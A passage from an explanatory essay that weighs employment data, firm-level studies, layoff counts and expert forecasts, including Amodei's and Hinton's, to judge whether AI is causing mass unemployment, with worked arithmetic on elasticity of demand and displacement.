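before: 7 ÷ (93 + 7) = 7.0%

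after: 8 ÷ (89 + 8) ≈ 8.2%

Employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 20%, but unemployment has risen by only 1.2 points, less than the difference in unemployment between the summers of 2022 and 2024. The 6 graduates who found other work may still be worse off in ways that unemployment figures do not measure, if their new work pays less or makes little use of their degrees.

Unemployment rates by occupation would not solve the problem either. Atkinson and Yamco point out that the survey records an unemployed person's most recent occupation. A computer science graduate who has only ever worked in a café therefore does not count as an unemployed programmer.

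### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure scores show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. If AI is reducing entry-level hiring directly, the decline should be greatest at firms that have adopted it. The firms in ADP's data are anonymous, so the data can't show whether this is true, but Danish researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's job and pay.

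For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, following employment until December 2024. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

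They found that early-career employment had also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Total hours at those workplaces had not changed by more than 2% relative to the others. The early-career share of jobs had not fallen by more than a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain a national fall of at most

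0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points,

or about a quarter of the actual fall of 0.6 points. Workers mostly used the time they saved for other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI output.

This is the strongest evidence that something other than AI use caused most of the early decline, at least in Denmark. But employers that had not adopted chatbots might also have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people soon. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would bias their estimates towards zero. The Danish data also end before AI agents became common at work, but that does not fully explain the contrast with the United States, because the ADP data already showed a large gap by 2024.

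*Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a newer Danish study by economists at the country's central bank, reaches a different conclusion. Using a sample of about 4,000 firms, it compares those that first adopted AI in 2023 with similar-sized firms in the same industry that never did. Over two years, employment at the adopting firms fell about 8% below its earlier trend. The loss was concentrated among people under 30 and came from reduced hiring. The study found no clear effect on young people's employment nationally, probably because those the adopting firms didn't hire found work elsewhere.

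The two studies define adoption differently. Bonin and colleagues used a survey about AI in general, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard asked about chatbots. Bonin and colleagues also measured each firm against its own growth before 2023. If the adopters had been growing unusually fast and were due to slow down anyway, this method would make their slowdown look like an effect of AI. They note that adopters did not diverge from non-adopters before 2023, but subtracting each firm's earlier trend would tend to produce that result.

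*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), however, linked American data on 21,559 firms' payments for AI to workforce records and found that entry-level employment rose by 12% after adoption at the firms that spent the most. Humlum also told NPR that heavy users "are hiring more than anyone else" (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). AI may not be the reason, because an expanding company has more money for both software and staff.

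*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) used data on all private-sector employment in Norway and found almost no difference in employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. From October 2022 to February 2026, employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed.

### Data that could separate AI from other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal dataset would record the age and occupation of every worker in the country and be updated frequently. This would show whether young people missing from ADP's firms had found similar jobs elsewhere. To identify the cause, researchers would also need to know when each firm began using AI, for which tasks, and how many beginners it had planned to hire.

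A large company could provide better evidence by introducing AI agents at randomly chosen branches first and comparing how many people under 26 each branch hired over the next two years. Random assignment would prevent the bias that arises because growing firms buy more AI. The experiment would miss jobs lost at competitors. Head office would also have to let branches make their own hiring decisions, because a company-wide hiring freeze would hide the effect.

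Researchers could also compare hiring before and after AI became able to do an occupation's tasks. The exposure scores in the ADP study are fixed, so they don't capture this timing. If an occupation became exposed only when agents improved in 2026, AI would be an unlikely explanation for a fall in hiring that began in 2020. If hiring instead fell soon after the agents improved, while it held steady in similar occupations whose work agents still couldn't do, the evidence that AI caused the fall would be much stronger.

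*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures exposure to AI by university subject, based on the jobs that recent graduates in each subject usually took, so that it can include people who never get hired. A computer science graduate working in a café would still count as having trained in an exposed subject.

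## Forecasts of mass unemployment against the employment figures

Slower hiring of beginners, even if AI caused all of it, falls well short of mass unemployment, which the first section defined as a rise of several percentage points in the national unemployment rate that lasts for years. Some well-known forecasts are widely remembered as predicting a rise at least that large, but several of them claimed less than that memory suggests. The boldest covers a period that won't end for more than three years.

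### What the forecasters said

The most quoted estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. Machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and an algorithm extended the labels to 702 occupations using ratings of skills such as originality and dexterity. "High risk" meant a probability above 70% that computers could do the work, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance.

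The 47% figure was an estimate of what computers could do, not a forecast of job losses. As a forecast, it would look bad so far, because American payrolls have grown from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 160 million. The estimate was also shaky because it treated each occupation as a single block of work. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk.

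Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said in 2016: "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the US has a shortage of radiologists, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Hinton was more accurate about the technology, since American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. But besides reading images, radiologists check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report. Following his advice would have made the shortage worse, though the shortage isn't evidence that AI created work for radiologists, because an ageing population needs more scans anyway.

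In May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Only the early end of that range has passed, and the period runs until May 2030. Employment of young Americans in exposed occupations has fallen by about 11% since 2022, far less than half. Unemployment is 4.0%, so reaching 10% by May 2030 would take a rise of 6 points in 42 months. That is slower than in the recession that began in December 2007, when unemployment rose by 5 points in 22 months, but the rise would have to continue for almost twice as long. There is no sign yet that it has started.

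Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has. This is a useful admission from someone whose company sells the technology, but he gave no number that anyone could check.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab organised the economists' statement of July 2026, which more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including 16 Nobel laureates. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes most of its four sentences. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which "could" transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did and "could" bring large-scale job displacement, along with major gains in living standards. They don't predict mass unemployment, so no employment figure in 2036 could prove them wrong. Their only firm claim is that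 leaders must act now to steer AI towards complementing people. That can be good advice even if the harm is unlikely, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. The signatures are evidence that many economists take the risk seriously, but they give little indication of how likely those economists think it is.

### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

The American unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0% in November 2026, partly because the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by about 178,000. According to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, it shrank by a million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration probably explain much of that. But suppose that the whole million had given up looking because of AI. With a labour force of about 170 million, of whom 6.8 million are unemployed,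 counting them would give

(6.8 + 1.0) ÷ (170 + 1.0) ≈ 4.6%.

That would be a worrying change, though still nowhere near 10%.

The weakness is in hiring. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would have produced. The report attributes the shortfall to jobs that employers never filled. If AI had caused the entire shortfall and everyone affected were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher. The true effect is probably smaller, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also reduced hiring. The estimate also assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace, which was not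 guaranteed.

More recent figures point the other way. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. However, openings do not always lead to hires, and the overall hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

Two studies of whether AI has changed the mix of occupations came to different conclusions. On October 14, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found that shifts between occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

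In *AI and the US labour market*, Moder and Pommer (2026) of the European Central Bank sorted American occupations by the risk that AI would substitute for workers. This risk depends on how exposed an occupation is to AI and how far AI complements the work. A computer programmer and a computer science teacher have the same exposure, for example, but the teacher has a lower risk because AI is better suited to helping with teaching. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% on average in high-risk occupations, such as graphic design, and grew by 13% in low-risk ones, such as electrical work. The gap was about 15 percentage points in a difference-in-differences estimate that allowed for differences between industries. Moder and Pommer found no significant effect on wages.

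Moder and Pommer conclude that AI has already moved jobs from one group of occupations to the other. This conclusion is too strong for their data, because they did not measure whether employers used AI, and their comparison starts three years before ChatGPT came out, so it includes the pandemic and the spread of remote work. In their favour, the gap widened faster after late 2022, and their definition of AI covers older tools such as automated translation, which could explain an earlier start.

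Even if AI caused the whole gap, 15 points would not mean that 15% of high-risk jobs had disappeared, because the gap also widens when workers move from high-risk to low-risk jobs. In a hypothetical example, there are 100 high-risk jobs and 100 low-risk jobs, and without AI both groups would grow to 105. AI then causes 7 people to take low-risk jobs instead of high-risk ones, so the totals are 98 and 112. The gap is 14 points, but there are still 210 jobs. The actual shift looks modest. High-risk occupations went from 35% of American employment to 33%, and low-risk ones from 23% to 25%. About 2% of workers would have to change groups to restore the 2019 mix.

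### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The official total for layoffs and other dismissals in September 2026 alone was 1.6 million. Over the 42 months of Goldman's count,

208,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 5,000 a month

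5,000 ÷ 1.6 million ≈ 0.3%, or about one layoff in 320.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job-cut announcements, reported a much more alarming figure. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of those announced that month. But most employers never announce their layoffs, so Challenger's total for May, about 96,000, was only 6% of a normal month's layoffs. The cuts attributed to AI were about 2.4% of the official monthly number of layoffs. By October, cuts attributed to AI had fallen to 1,265, the lowest monthly count of the year.

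Goldman's count may be too low because it relies on companies' own explanations. It includes only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes, teams that shrink as people leave, and companies that keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) suggests that these omissions matter. It found that since language models arrived, the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI than for others, which a count of layoffs could not detect.

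The count can also be too high, because companies look better to investors if they attribute layoffs to adopting AI than if they admit they hired too many people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat, arguing that until December 2025 it could not do the jobs that companies were cutting. He invests in AI companies, so he has reason to play down the losses, but companies do have the incentive he describes. Some layoffs are hard to classify, such as when a company dismisses people to pay for data centres even though AI cannot do their work.

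These errors are unlikely to hide mass unemployment. If companies admitted to only one in ten of their AI layoffs, the true number would be 50,000 a month, or about 3% of all layoffs. Goldman, which tried to measure AI's effect beyond announced layoffs, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Over a year that is less than 0.1% of American jobs.

AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centres are 319,000 above the trend since 2022. Subtracting this estimate from the count of announcements would be a mistake, because it is measured relative to a trend and the building work ends when the data centres are finished.

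### Why doubling productivity can add jobs

If AI lets each worker produce twice as much, an industry needs half as many workers to make the same amount. It may not make the same amount, though, because lower costs can reduce prices and customers then buy more. How much more depends on the *elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If output per worker doubles, the price halves and the elasticity is ε, then

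new employment ÷ old employment = 2^ε ÷ 2.

With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise to 141% of their old level and employment falls to 71%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 283% and employment rises to 141%. The table shows two other cases.

| Elasticity of demand | Output per worker doubles, price halves | Output per worker doubles, price falls by a quarter | Output per worker rises tenfold, price falls to a tenth |
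|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 58% | 32% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 77% | 316% |

As the middle case shows, employment in the industry falls even when demand is elastic if weak competition lets companies keep much of the saving as profit. Elasticity can also change over time. The economist James Bessen found that jobs in American textiles and steel grew for decades as productivity rose, then declined once people had most of the cloth and steel they wanted.

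A decline in one industry does not have to raise unemployment across the economy. In the first row of the table, customers buy 141% as much at half the price, so they spend 71% of what they used to and have the other 29% left for other things. If that money supports as many jobs elsewhere as it did in this industry, it can employ everyone the industry no longer needs. In the third row, customers spend 41% more on this product and therefore less on others, which limits the overall gain in jobs. Elasticity mostly affects where the jobs will be. Unemployment depends more on whether total spending keeps up and on how long people take to move into new jobs, which some, such as a 50-year-old translator, may never do.

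### Tasks, bottlenecks and new work

AI rarely takes over a whole job at once, and the tasks left to people limit output because nothing gets finished without them. If people still do a share h of the work and the AI's part takes no time, output per worker can rise by a factor of 1 ÷ h. Automating half the work doubles output per worker, and automating 90% raises it tenfold.

Amodei has since made a similar point by citing the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. If AI does 90% of a job, Amodei said, "everyone does the 10% of the job". As the last column of the table shows, all the workers would keep their jobs only if customers wanted ten times as much of the product at a tenth of the price. Such an increase in demand is plausible for software but much less plausible for tax returns.

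The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the human part of the work grows as AI improves, because someone has to supervise and check the results. If AI did nine-tenths of a job and checking took as long as the remaining tenth, output per worker would rise fivefold instead of tenfold. Better models may need less checking, so this protection for jobs could be temporary.

*The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, sets out a widely used theory of automation based on tasks. Automation displaces people from some tasks but also raises productivity, which increases demand for the tasks people still do. The economy also keeps producing new tasks in which people have an advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people do 100 kinds of task and automation takes 20. If 20 new ones appear, people still have 100, though many have had to learn something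 new. If only 5 appear, they have 85. This need not mean 15% unemployment, since more people can work on each remaining task, probably for lower pay.

New kinds of work have so far made up for those that disappeared, which supports the optimists. But the theory does not guarantee that new tasks will appear as fast as old ones disappear.

### If AI does every task more cheaply

All these arguments depend on people remaining better or cheaper than AI at something. The economist Anton Korinek has studied what happens if that stops being true. When h reaches zero, no bottleneck remains, and AI can also do the new tasks.

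A standard reply is that people will still have work because of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is correct, but it implies only that people could find work at some wage. If AI can do an hour of someone's work for $2, no employer has a reason to pay that person more than $2 an hour. Few people could live on that, and a minimum wage would make hiring them at that rate illegal. People might keep jobs in which customers want a human, such as priest or footballer, or which the law reserves for humans, such as judge. Those jobs seem unlikely to employ 160 million Americans.

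Past experience is a weak guide to AI that could do all human work, because every earlier technology left tasks that only people could do. Employment figures may also give little warning. In a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can rise for years as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, and then collapse as AI takes over the last ones. The model does not show that AI will get that far. In 1965, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years, and he was badly wrong about the date. But AI can now finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so the possibility that it will do all human work deserves more attention than it did in his time.

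### Slow adoption or a delayed shock

The optimists' strongest argument about timing is that organisations change slowly, whatever the technology can do. Goldman's tracker shows that 25% of American workplaces use AI in any business function, up only 0.4 percentage points since the previous reading. The political writer Richard Hanania lists reasons why managers keep staff whose work AI could do, including wanting people to boss around and not wanting to feel like a bad guy. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) predicts a long series of changes, rapid for some occupations but spread over years and probably decades. Berger expects many of them to be painful, but is reasonably confident that AI will not cause unemployment that is as bad as in 2009–13 and lasts even longer.

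The opposing argument is that the job losses will come in a recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites evidence from Goldman's Joseph Briggs that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 without recovering. Hanania's reasons for keeping people fit this pattern fairly well, since a manager who can afford surplus staff in a good year may have to dismiss them in a bad one.

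Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of American workers, or about 15 million people over a decade. How much unemployment this causes depends on how concentrated the losses are:

extra people unemployed ≈ people displaced per month × average months out of work

The same total job losses could raise unemployment slightly or severely, depending on their timing and how long people stayed out of work. If the losses spread evenly over ten years and people took six months to find work, 750,000 more people would be unemployed at any time (125,000 a month × 6 months), adding about 0.4 points to the rate. If the losses all came in a two-year recession and people took a year, 7.5 million more would be unemployed (625,000 a month × 12 months), adding about 4.4 points on top of the recession's ordinary effect. Amodei's 10% unemployment rate would require about 10 million more unemployed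 people. If each were out of work for a year, 850,000 people would have to lose their jobs every month, 170 times the rate at which companies have attributed layoffs to AI.

Briggs's historical estimates are much milder than the two-year example. A technology-driven gain in productivity raised unemployment by only 0.1 to 0.2 points more when unemployment was already rising than at other times. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each point that national unemployment rose. At that rate, a recession that raised unemployment by 4 points would reduce employment in those occupations by an extra 16%, which would be severe for the people in them but small for the whole economy. These estimates come from technologies that could do far fewer tasks than current AI, so they may be too low.

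A quiet labour market fits both accounts, so the prediction of a delayed shock is hard to refute while the economy grows. Goldman gives a rough date, expecting low hiring and low layoffs to last through 2027 and AI to have a larger impact in later years. The next recession would be a better test. If Briggs is right, the occupations most exposed to AI should lose more jobs than they did in earlier downturns of similar depth, and not regain them when the economy recovers.
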